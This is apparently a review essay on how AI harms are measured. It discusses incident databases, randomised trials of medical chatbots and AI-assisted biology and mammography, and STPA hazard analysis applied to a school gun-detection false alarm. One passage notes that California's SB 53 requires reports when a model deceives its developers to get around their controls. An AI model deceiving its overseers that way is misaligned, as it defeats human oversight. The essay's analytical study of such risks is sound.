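Li and colleagues' study is a useful comparison because it excludes the OECD collection, which supplied 86% of the incidents involving children. They considered that collection too broad and objected to its automatic selection. They coded 499 generative AI incidents and recorded every failure mode that applied, so the shares in their row of the table below add up to more than 100%.

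| | Incidents | What coders recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raji and colleagues | 283, up to 2021 | How the technology failed | Only failures of the technology, by selection |
| Li and colleagues | 499, generative AI | Every failure that applied | Use 60%, development and evaluation 24%, design 22%, release 2% |
| Jiao and colleagues | 1,331, children | The most proximal failure | Human, organisational and contextual 59%, misuse 22%, model behaviour 15%, privacy 4% |
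| AI Incident Database | 988, all kinds | Whether the main cause was AI or human | AI 71%, human 28%, other 1% |

Li and colleagues allowed an incident to have several causes, so they could record that fake citations in court required both a chatbot that invented them and a lawyer or litigant who didn't check. But they assigned only 557 failure modes to 499 incidents, or about 1.1 per incident, while Pittaras and McGregor reported 3.78 technical causes per incident. People who look for technical causes evidently find more of them. News stories also tend to describe what somebody did with a system in more detail than how its developers built it.

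The figures from the AI Incident Database seem to contradict the others. Software classified the incidents using a scheme from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that counts an incident as caused by AI if it arises from the system's own decisions or actions. Under this rule, discrimination by a hiring program would count as caused by AI even if managers knew about the problem when they bought the program. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Risk Repository*, the source of the scheme, that many risks emerge from the interaction between human decisions and AI behaviour. When they coded risks from published frameworks, they put 21% in the "other" category, which includes such risks. The software put less than 1% of the incidents in that category, so it must have labelled nearly all the joint causes "AI" or "human".

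Part of the disagreement may reflect a real change in the incidents themselves. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Timeline*, the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share attributed to humans rose every year. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for around half of all reported incidents. Many of Raji and colleagues' cases involve programs that made wrong decisions about benefits or visas, while many recent incidents involve deepfakes, which do harm because they are convincing. The initiative calls these trends indicative, since software classified the incidents and reporting is voluntary.

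Deliberate misuse is a large category in both recent studies. Malicious use appears in 198 of Li and colleagues' 499 incidents and is the most proximal failure in 228 of the 1,331 involving children. This is good evidence that much harm happens without any malfunction. It is weaker evidence against technical safety research, because Google DeepMind's strategy already treats misuse as one of its two main targets. Such research would be most likely to miss harms that come from organisations' own decisions. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) attributes many of the 202 privacy and ethical incidents it analyses to poor organisational decisions and legal non-compliance, but one would most expect to find such causes in incidents of that kind.

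### What people did afterwards

Responses to incidents are a different kind of evidence about who has to act when AI causes harm. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used language models to extract and classify the responses reported in news articles about 9,705 entries from the three collections, with one article per entry. They could classify 6,893 of the entries. They started from an existing MIT list of ways to reduce AI risk, but had to add four categories: corrections and restrictions, legal and regulatory action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. More than three-quarters of the classified entries included at least one of these four.

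Lists of recommended safeguards therefore omit much of what happens after an incident. The response to an incident isn't enough to establish its cause, because people also sue over faulty software. Popchanovska and colleagues didn't check whether the reported responses were carried out or worked. They argue that denial can prolong harm by delaying the feedback that regulators and courts need before they can act.

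### Harm that never becomes an incident

An incident database can't show how often AI causes harm, because nobody records the uses that go well. Mengesha and colleagues illustrate the problem with conversations in which American users asked chatbots for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They combined figures from OpenAI with estimates of how many people use chatbots.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
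|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |

The number of bad conversations rose by about two-thirds, but the proportion of conversations that went badly fell from about 60% to about a third, because newer models gave better answers in OpenAI's tests. These rough estimates assume that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and Mengesha and colleagues' model gives only a 59% probability that conversations became safer while their number grew. If the estimates are right, technical work made each conversation safer while wider use increased the total harm, and the incident counts could not have shown either change.

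Counts also ignore the size of each incident. In Michigan, a program called MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud, and one of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy. A database may give this case the same weight as a single offensive chatbot reply. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists as unresolved whether harm from one model to many people should count as one incident or many. Until researchers settle this, the share of incidents with a given cause is a poor guide to how much of the harm that cause accounts for, and an even poorer guide to where the most serious harm comes from.

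Collections of AI incidents mostly miss slow and private harms, because someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved and tell somebody who will publish it. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No applicant can afford to challenge it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces it. Jiao and colleagues likewise expect their data to understate emotional dependence and subtle persuasion, and none of their reports contains a child's own account.

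These gaps probably make structural harm look rarer than it is. But companies also have little reason to publish the defects they find during development, so technical problems are missing too, and nobody knows which omission is larger.

The closest thing to an incident database for disasters that haven't happened would be a record of near misses, which other high-risk industries collect systematically. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires developers to report some near misses. They must file a report if a model deceives them to get around their controls, other than in a test designed to provoke such deception, and the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe. This applies even if nobody has been hurt, but the law doesn't require the state to make the reports public.

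## What trials show when people use a tested model

A randomised trial can show what would have happened without AI, which an incident database can't. Researchers randomly assign people to use a model or work without it, then count both good and bad outcomes. Trials can also test an assumption behind model-level evaluation, that a model which does well by itself will help the people who use it. To do this, researchers need scores on the same task for the model alone, people without the model, and people with it. If people do no better with the model than without it, the model's own score was a poor guide to its usefulness.

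### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 1,298 adults in Britain. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed conditions that could explain the symptoms.

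For each of one or two scenarios, participants had to choose a level of care and name the conditions they had considered. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models.

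Choosing the right level of care matters more for safety than naming the condition, since someone who calls an ambulance for a brain haemorrhage doesn't need to know the diagnosis. The gap was much smaller on this measure, with the models alone choosing correctly in 56.3% of cases and their users in less than 44.2%. The users' results were not significantly different from the control group's. The chatbots didn't help people decide where to go, but there is no good evidence that they made those decisions worse.

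Information got lost between users and models in both directions. In conversations with users, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, partly because users left out symptoms. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant with gallstones who reported severe stomach pains but left out details such as where the pain was and how often it came. The model suggested indigestion. Of the 30 conversations Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later.

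Users then picked out the correct suggestions little better than if they had chosen at random. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct.

The models were also inconsistent. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. According to StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, the second user hadn't mentioned how suddenly the headache began. The blog adds that doctors are trained to ask about such things. It would therefore be unfair to blame users for all the missing information.

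The 94.9% figure is a generous baseline because doctors wrote the scenarios and included the relevant details. Part of the gap comes from the difference between a well-written case and a patient's own account, and would exist whoever gave the advice. But exam questions also include the relevant details, and developers often cite exam results as evidence that a model is ready for medical use. Salisbury (2026), in *AI medical chatbots*, compares the problem to a drug that works in a test tube but not in a patient.

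Bean and colleagues tested two cheaper substitutes for human participants. One was a set of 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded in that scenario. The other substitute was a second language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results showed no relationship to how hard real people found each scenario. This comparison is rough because it used only ten simulated conversations per model and scenario, but it gives developers reason for caution about studying long conversations with simulated users alone.

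### Trials with newer models and trained users

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. But one of the researchers, a family doctor, says in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain.

Some of the newer evidence can't settle the matter because it involves no users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes how a health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026 responded to scenarios written by clinicians. The service recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues in response that the format of such a test affects how often a model appears to fail, but that study had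 no human participants either.

In *SymptomAI*, a study closer to ordinary use, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to one of five versions of a chatbot. The users described their own symptoms. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four collected more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Among users who later reported a diagnosis from a clinician, these four were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led version.

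This suggests that developers can recover much of the information that users leave out, and the fix is technical, since the versions differed only in their instructions. But Breda and colleagues measured whether the chatbot's list contained the right diagnosis. They didn't compare users' decisions with those of people who had no chatbot, so their results don't show whether users would have picked the right condition from the list or gone to the right place for care.

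People with medical training seem to get more out of a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students. Those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On a case of a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with a model were right and none of the others were.

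In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), the system received each multiple-choice question on skin disease directly, so the 46 physicians did not have to describe symptoms to it. They answered alone, then saw the system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that the system was right in about 87.5% of the same 736 decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by always agreeing with it.

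| Trial and task | Model alone | People alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues: name a relevant condition | 94.9% | Better than with a model | Under 34.5% |
| Bean and colleagues: choose the level of care | 56.3% | About the same as with a model | Under 44.2% |
| Medical students: diagnose a rheumatic disease | Not compared here | 32.4% | 77.5% |
| Chanda and colleagues: answer questions on skin disease | About 87.5% | 70.8% | 82.6% |

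The average in Chanda and colleagues' study obscures a less welcome result in the 48 decisions where the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and because the researchers didn't assign the sources at random, the physicians may simply have been less sure of themselves in the second group of cases. But if the pattern holds, adding sources to a model's answers helps people accept good advice and also makes the remaining bad advice harder to reject.

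A single trial can't show how much models help clinicians in general. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises reviews from that year that combined many studies. Clinicians with a language model did better on average than those without one on several measures of diagnosis, but the size of the benefit varied with the model, the study design and the type of case. Trials with favourable results may also have been more likely to be published.

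### Novices in a biology laboratory

Test scores can make a model seem more helpful in medicine than it is, and they may also make the threat from dangerous uses seem greater than it is. Language models outperform experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, which has led to fears that they could help an untrained person make a virus. But nobody had run a large trial to see whether models help novices do physical laboratory work.

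*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

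The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

Three findings may help explain why such capable models helped so little. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone. Two-fifths of the participants with models never uploaded an image, so the models had no pictures of what had gone wrong at the bench. The models also frequently gave wrong answers on the DNA task, and a novice would struggle to notice the errors.

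The models may still have made a difference. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with models got further through the tasks at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and more of them grew cells successfully (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance). In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

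The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models on people like these, and weak evidence against a moderate one. It also couldn't directly test "the model alone", because a language model can't do physical lab work. A company that sets its risk thresholds by written tests has to guess how much of a model's knowledge a novice could use. In this case, specialists and experienced forecasters guessed too high, predicting that 27% of the people with models would finish.

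### Testing a whole screening programme

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening went further than most by testing an entire way of organising the work. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial randomly assigned 105,915 eligible women between April 2021 and December 2022.

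In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, software first estimated each woman's risk. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes, one radiologist then read the low- and intermediate-risk scans, two read the high-risk ones, and the software assisted them.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. Finding more cancers at a screening isn't enough to show that the programme works better, since some of them might never have caused illness. The figures below come from HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) and Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

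| | With AI | Two radiologists | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% | Statistically significant |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% | None |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | Not statistically significant |

The 12% fall in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial did establish that the new arrangement was "non-inferior", meaning that any increase in interval cancers was very unlikely to exceed a limit fixed in advance. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found false alarms in 1.5% of women in both groups. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that the arrangement also reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

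This is a clear success for AI, and it owes as much to how the readings were organized as to the software. Another trial kept both radiologists for every scan and added AI as an independent third reader, which would save no reading time. Neither trial tested what a clinic would be doing if it bought the Swedish software and had one radiologist read every scan. Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, concludes from the Swedish results that "AI-enabled single reading may be a viable alternative" to having two readers, although two radiologists still read the high-risk scans in that trial.

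### What a control group adds, and what it leaves out

The rates in the Swedish trial imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. A journalist who heard about one of the 82 could fairly report that AI-supported screening had missed a woman's cancer, and the story could enter an incident database. Readers would need the control group's results to see that ordinary screening missed at least as many. They would need the same comparison to judge a report of a chatbot user who stayed at home with a serious illness, because people without chatbots chose the wrong level of care about as often.

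Trials can also detect harm that individual users may not notice. A physician who gives up a correct answer because of a model's convincing citation may never find out, but a researcher who knows the correct answers can count how often this happens.

However, a trial only detects the effects its designers measure. The hospital program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied might have looked like a success if researchers had tested it by its effect on spending, even while sicker Black patients continued to miss out on extra care. A trial also misses harm to people outside it. The girls in Almendralejo never used the app that produced fake nude images of them, so a trial comparing users with non-users would have left them out.

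Most trials are also short. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 to deal with imaginary illnesses, and the participants weren't in pain or frightened. A trial like that couldn't have detected the kind of dependence a fourteen-year-old developed on a Character.AI persona over several months. The Swedish trial was much longer, but even it can't show whether radiologists who rely on software for ten years will become worse at reading scans without it.

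Institutions may also change in response to a successful trial. Once software has cut the reading work by 44%, a hospital has a reason to employ fewer radiologists, and may later have too few to give the high-risk scans a second reading. A health service might close a telephone advice line because patients can ask a chatbot instead. Whether it should, and who gets a say, are political questions that researchers can't answer by comparing two groups of patients under the same health service. Researchers can study some of these effects by randomising whole hospitals or following them for years, but that costs much more and the software will probably change in the meantime.

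### Will better models close the gap?

One could reply that these failures are temporary, because a better model would ask about the missing symptoms, explain its advice clearly and make fewer mistakes. Breda and colleagues' results support the first of these predictions. The models themselves also have plenty of room to improve, since those in Bean and colleagues' trial chose the wrong level of care in 44% of cases even when given all the facts.

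But users don't necessarily do better with a more capable model. Of the three models Bean and colleagues tested, Command R+ was the worst at naming relevant conditions when working alone, yet it mentioned a relevant one most often in conversation with users (though the margins of error overlap). Its users named the fewest relevant conditions in their final answers. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether users will benefit.

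If people do learn to follow a very accurate model, the outcome will depend mostly on how often the model is right, which would strengthen the case for technical research. But the habit of following the model would also make human review a weaker safeguard by encouraging automation complacency, which Uber failed to guard against in Tempe.

In biology, closing the gap would be harmful, because a model that could watch a novice work and correct each mistake might turn knowledge that is now mostly harmless into a practical danger. We therefore can't assume that the reassuring result from 2025 holds for later models. Repeating the trial for every release would be difficult. Hong and colleagues' participants spent eight weeks in the laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during that time.

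## Methods for assessing the whole system, and their record

A trial can only measure the harms its designers thought to look for, so somebody has to work out beforehand what could go wrong. One way to do this is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas teach in their handbook. It builds on Leveson's view of accidents as failures of control. The analyst names the losses to avoid, diagrams who controls what, looks for actions that would be unsafe, and traces how each could come about. Engineers already use STPA in transport, energy and defence, and researchers have begun to apply it to AI. A false alarm at an American school can serve as a worked example.

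### A bag of chips at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen finished a bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, and put the bag in his pocket. Minutes later, police officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. The school district uses Omnilert software to scan images from about 7,000 cameras for guns, and the software had misidentified the bag as a gun.

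The Banner, a local news outlet, reports that people had two chances to catch the mistake. Omnilert's staff looked at the image, thought it showed a gun and passed it on. The district's security office then reviewed the alert, saw that there was no weapon and cancelled it. But the alert had also gone to the school's administrators, and the principal didn't know about the cancellation. She contacted the police officer assigned to the school, who called the county police.

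Spokespeople for the company and the district said the technology had worked as intended. Jiao and colleagues had to choose a single cause when they coded this case, but STPA doesn't require an analyst to do that.

### The four steps

In the first step, the analyst names the losses and hazards and draws a boundary around what the people involved can control. For a school, the losses should include a gunman killing or injuring someone, and police injuring, killing or traumatising someone who is unarmed. If the analyst lists only the first, calling the police quickly always looks safe, and what happened to Allen doesn't count as a loss. The hazard corresponding to the second is that armed officers confront people because of a false alert.

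*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains that a hazard can be turned into a constraint by stating what must not happen. Here, the constraint might be that police must not act on an alert after the security office has cancelled it.

The second step is a diagram of controllers, the actions each can take and the information each receives.

| Controller | What it can do | What it had to go on at Kenwood |
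|---|---|---|
| Detection software | Flag a possible gun | Camera images |
| Omnilert's reviewers | Pass the alert on or discard it | An image that looked to them like a gun |
| District security office | Cancel the alert | The image, a short video and the camera's location |
| Principal | Call in the school's police officer | The alert, but not the cancellation |
| County police | Send armed officers | A call from the school's officer |

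The table shows a gap near the bottom, where the security office could cancel an alert but seems to have had no reliable way to call off the police response. Maryland's inspector general for education found that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR 2 News.

In the third step, the analyst goes through each action and asks when taking it, omitting it, mistiming it or continuing it for too long would be dangerous. At Kenwood, the list might include these:

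- The security office cancels an alert without making sure that the principal knows.
- The principal calls in the police after the office has cancelled.
- The cancellation reaches the officers only after they have drawn their guns.
- Officers keep a student in handcuffs after finding that he has no weapon.
- The security office cancels an alert about a real gun.

The fourth step is to work out why a sensible person would do any of these things. The principal may have been too busy to read the cancellation, or it may never have reached her. The rules may also have been unclear. A district spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol, then clarified that administrators are expected to work directly with the central security office. If the spokesperson was unsure of the rule, a principal who thought there was a gunman outside could easily have been unsure too.

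Each explanation suggests a different fix. If the message got lost, the district should require everyone who receives an alert to acknowledge its cancellation. If the rule was unclear, it could let only the security office call the police. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same product but sends alerts only to its security team. Its head of school safety told The Banner that "principals are not security experts", and that his team can usually identify a flagged student and contact the parents if the weapon turns out to be a toy.

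Sending every alert through one office may delay help when the gun is real. STPA makes the conflict between the two losses easier to see, but somebody still has to decide how much delay is acceptable.

### Why technical and organisational repairs multiply

Invented figures illustrate how the repairs combine. Suppose a school system's software makes 2,000 scans a day and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of them. That is two false alarms a day, or 360 in a 180-day school year. The table shows how many false alarms would reach the police with a detector that makes a tenth as many, with a human check that stops 95% of them, and with both.

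| | Original detector | Detector ten times better |
|---|---|---|
| No human check | 360 | 36 |
| Human check stops 95% | 18 | About 2 |

Each repair removes a share of whatever the other leaves, so their effects multiply. An engineer who dismisses the human check as somebody else's job loses a twentyfold reduction, and a critic who considers the detector's accuracy irrelevant loses a tenfold one.

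The multiplication assumes that reviewers would catch the same share of the better detector's false alarms. They would probably catch a smaller share, because the remaining false alarms would be the ones that look most like guns. Omnilert's spokesperson said that the Kenwood image looks like a gun to most people even when they know it isn't one, though Allen, who saw the image, disagreed. If reviewers stopped only 70% of the 36 remaining false alarms, about 11 would reach the police instead of 2, which is still fewer than with either repair alone.

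The 95% figure also has to account for communication, since at Kenwood the police came even though the security office had recognised the mistake. The table also leaves out real guns, which a stricter detector or a hasty reviewer might miss.

### Three layers of evaluation

STPA identifies what could go wrong, but someone still has to measure how often it does. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divide the measurements into three layers. Capability evaluation tests the AI system and its parts. Human interaction evaluation studies what happens when people use it. Systemic impact evaluation examines its effects on society, the economy and the environment. Their main example is misinformation, but the same layers apply to the school detector.

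| Layer | Misinformation | School gun detector |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | How often does the system produce false statements? | How often does the software flag harmless objects or miss guns? |
| Human interaction | Do readers believe them, and does labelling AI content help? | Do reviewers and principals recognise a false alarm under pressure? |
| Systemic impact | Do people lose trust in shared sources of information? | Do police come to schools more often, and do students behave differently? |

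Students' behaviour may well change. Allen told The Banner that he still felt comfortable going to school but planned to stay indoors after football practice.

Weidinger and colleagues, who all worked at Google DeepMind, regard capability tests as necessary but not sufficient. Developers and others can work on all three layers at once, and a result in one can point to a problem in another. For instance, if a system performs worse for some groups of users, those groups may later benefit less from it across a whole economy.

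They also surveyed the evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of in October 2023. Most were at the capability layer, and evaluations at the other two layers were rare. Three-quarters covered text, four evaluations covered audio, and none covered video. The survey is now three years old, and researchers have since run trials with users, such as those on medical advice and laboratory work. It also counted only evaluations already applied to generative systems, so it left out studies of other kinds of AI in hospitals or police forces.

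The systemic layer is the hardest to evaluate, because many of its effects appear only once a system is widely used, and by then it is difficult to withdraw. Weidinger and colleagues suggest using forecasts and evidence from comparable technologies in the meantime. A developer can use these to identify a possible effect, but they are weak evidence that it won't happen.

### Starting from the harm

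An essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute recommends that policymakers start with a harm, map the people, organisations and technology that produce it, and then choose where to intervene. Safety assessments often start instead with something a model can do and ask what harm might follow. With that approach, each company may reduce the hazards in its own component without much reducing the harm. The essay also recommends that organisations deploying AI assess their intended use, not every risk the technology might pose, and that outside experts take part in the decisions.

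Its worked example is sexual images that people make or share without the consent of the person shown, as students did in Almendralejo. Many organisations can intervene:

- Companies that compile training data can remove such images once, which helps with every model trained on that data.
- Model developers can test for such outputs and filter them.
- Payment companies can refuse to serve businesses that sell the images.
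- Websites can take them down when a victim reports them, as a 2025 US law requires.

The essay suggests matching each job to whoever has the right mix of independence, expertise, capacity and ability to represent the people affected. StopNCII, a non-profit that works with victims, may be better placed than an AI company to identify which images are abusive.

This approach allows for plenty of technical work. When a model produces a fake nude image of a real person, the output is itself the harm, and according to the essay, filtering by developers is well suited to preventing it. But a company whose business is making such images has no reason to filter them, so someone else has to act. The essay describes laws and voluntary commitments but doesn't measure whether abuse has fallen, so its example offers a plausible plan without evidence that it works.

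### Who decides which losses count

Everything in an STPA depends on the list of losses, so leaving people out at the start can bias the whole analysis. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied the method to software that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. They listed four losses: death or injury of a baby, wasted time, damage to the physician's reputation, and loss of patient privacy. Their information came mainly from a published article and a meeting with the project's developer and data scientist. Parents might have added another loss, such as the distress of watching their baby go through needless blood tests.

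The two main arguments for asking the people affected are that they may know about harms designers have never encountered, and that it seems unfair for others to decide alone which of those harms matter. The people asked may still disagree with each other. At a school, some parents may worry most about a shooting, while some students worry more about armed police.

de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, tested a form of participation in a Dutch city. The city uses a program called Avola, which applies the written rules of welfare law, to advise caseworkers on who is eligible for benefits. The city describes Avola in a public register of its algorithms. Eight people took part in the study: four municipal employees, two employees of the municipal ombudsman (who mediates between residents and the city) and two from civil society organisations.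 Six of them added to a map of the system, and the researchers used the results in a full STPA.

The participants raised problems that weren't visible in the register. In the register, the city emphasises that a caseworker makes the final decision. But a participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that the register couldn't show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time, for example, and may have to justify every disagreement with Avola to quality-control staff.

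The researchers also obtained the city's assessment of Avola's effect on fundamental rights. The register records only that the assessment took place. In answer to the form's question about errors, someone had written that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". If officials also handle complaints one at a time, nobody may notice the same mistake recurring.

These scenarios describe what could go wrong, and the researchers found no evidence in the assessment that Avola had violated anyone's rights. No welfare applicants took part. The ombudsman's employees added the least to the map and doubted that it suited their work. One observed that the conversation between resident and caseworker was the only human connection on the map. The study is therefore better evidence for involving well-informed outsiders than for involving the people who bear the losses.

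### What the methods have found

Rismani and colleagues give the fullest account of applying STPA to different kinds of AI. Besides the sepsis warning, they studied software that learns how much insulin to give people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They drew nine control diagrams and found that the four steps still worked, with some changes.

One change let a component switch roles. The sepsis software advises doctors, but it is effectively in control if a hospital requires them to follow its warnings. Another change added a type of scenario in which retraining or wider use changes a system's capabilities faster than anyone updates the safeguards.

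They also identified a hazard that testing the sepsis software alone would miss. Even if the software passed an accuracy test, it could contribute to a death if a doctor trusted a wrong warning or misunderstood a correct one. The result is useful, but one researcher led all three analyses, and Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst's values and assumptions affect the outcome. They suggest having several analysts examine the same system and comparing the hazards they find.

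Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024), in *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*, looked at how officials think about these risks. They interviewed twelve people from ten Dutch public organisations, including data scientists, managers and supervisors. The interviewees named five sources of risk: complicated organisations, poor safety culture, lack of knowledge, poor data or algorithms, and the complexity of the systems themselves. They did not mention four things that system safety considers essential:

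- stating explicitly which accidents to prevent and what the system must never do
- designing for causes outside the software, such as bias in how an organisation collects its data
- deciding who controls each hazard
- watching for a gradual drift towards higher risk

Delfos and colleagues conclude that these four deserve more attention. They may be right, but their reasoning favours system safety almost whatever the interviewees say. They treated any mention of something the theory predicts as support for the theory, and when no interviewee mentioned it, they treated that as a gap in current practice. Only an answer that contradicted the theory would have counted against it. They also asked broad questions about "the risks", so an official who didn't mention gradual drift may still have been watching for it.

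In the interviews, several officials worried about safety checklists, and one said they make people "stop thinking". An STPA hazard analysis could have the same effect if staff complete it because a regulator demands it.

Newer studies extend the method to other systems. "Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts" examines a model that a large Dutch city once used to look for welfare fraud, and identifies five types of hazard that could have resulted from its use. "Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk" applies STPA to the most advanced AI models. One of its constraints is that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed a model's actual capabilities and autonomy.

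### More hazards found, but fewer harms?

None of these studies measured whether people came to less harm after an analysis. Their results are lists of hazards, scenarios and missing safeguards. A longer list isn't necessarily better, because trivial hazards can distract from serious ones and an organisation may never act on what it learns. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) surveyed 31 papers that adapt the method to machine learning, because it was unclear how effective or general these adaptations were.

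The closest thing to evidence about outcomes comes from Google. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that two engineers there spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of an online service. They found defects and estimated that doing the analysis at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging, but it is a hindsight judgement about outages rather than a measured fall in harm.

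The Kenwood example also benefits from hindsight, because it is easy to list a missed cancellation as an unsafe action once we know that the principal missed one. A fairer test would give analysts a description of the system written before the incident, then check whether they predicted the failure and how many of the other failures they predicted never happened.

Rismani and colleagues point to the long record of hazard analysis in aviation and nuclear power. That record is a good reason to try hazard analysis on AI, but it can't show how much of those industries' safety is due to the analysis, because they also have trained operators, strict regulators and a practice of investigating accidents.

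Better evidence is possible. The Swedish screening trial compared two ways of organising the same work, and a government could do the same with welfare offices. It could randomly choose which offices get a hazard analysis and the resulting repairs, then compare how often each group wrongly refuses benefits. Armed responses to false alarms are much rarer, so studying them would require many school districts and several years.

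### General-purpose models and distant developers

An STPA needs a boundary, which is hard to draw for a general-purpose model because people can use it for almost anything. When Rismani and colleagues studied image generators, "use of the demo" was too vague for them to tell whether anyone could control a given hazard. They narrowed the boundary to making and distributing a particular output, such as a storyboard. Within that boundary, an artist chooses the prompts, filters screen the images and somebody decides whether to publish. This makes the analysis manageable, but it covers only one of a huge number of uses.

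A developer can separately analyse what it controls in every use, such as who gets access, what the filters block and what its staff monitor. The constraint that safeguards must match a model's capabilities belongs in this analysis. Checking that constraint requires knowing what the model can do, so assessing the whole system still depends on good model-level evaluation.

Developers also can't see or control everything their customers do. The Knight Institute essay therefore makes the deployer responsible for the particular use. The Kenwood case partly supports this, because Omnilert didn't decide whom Baltimore County would notify, and Charles County decided differently with the same product.

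But deployers don't always have the expertise. Delfos and colleagues heard that Dutch public bodies often get their knowledge of machine learning from temporary consultants and lose it when the consultants leave. A supplier may also see patterns that a customer can't. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports Omnilert's claim that more than 600 schools in 50 districts have used its technology. If a problem occurred once in each district, Omnilert would suspect a design flaw where each customer saw only bad luck.

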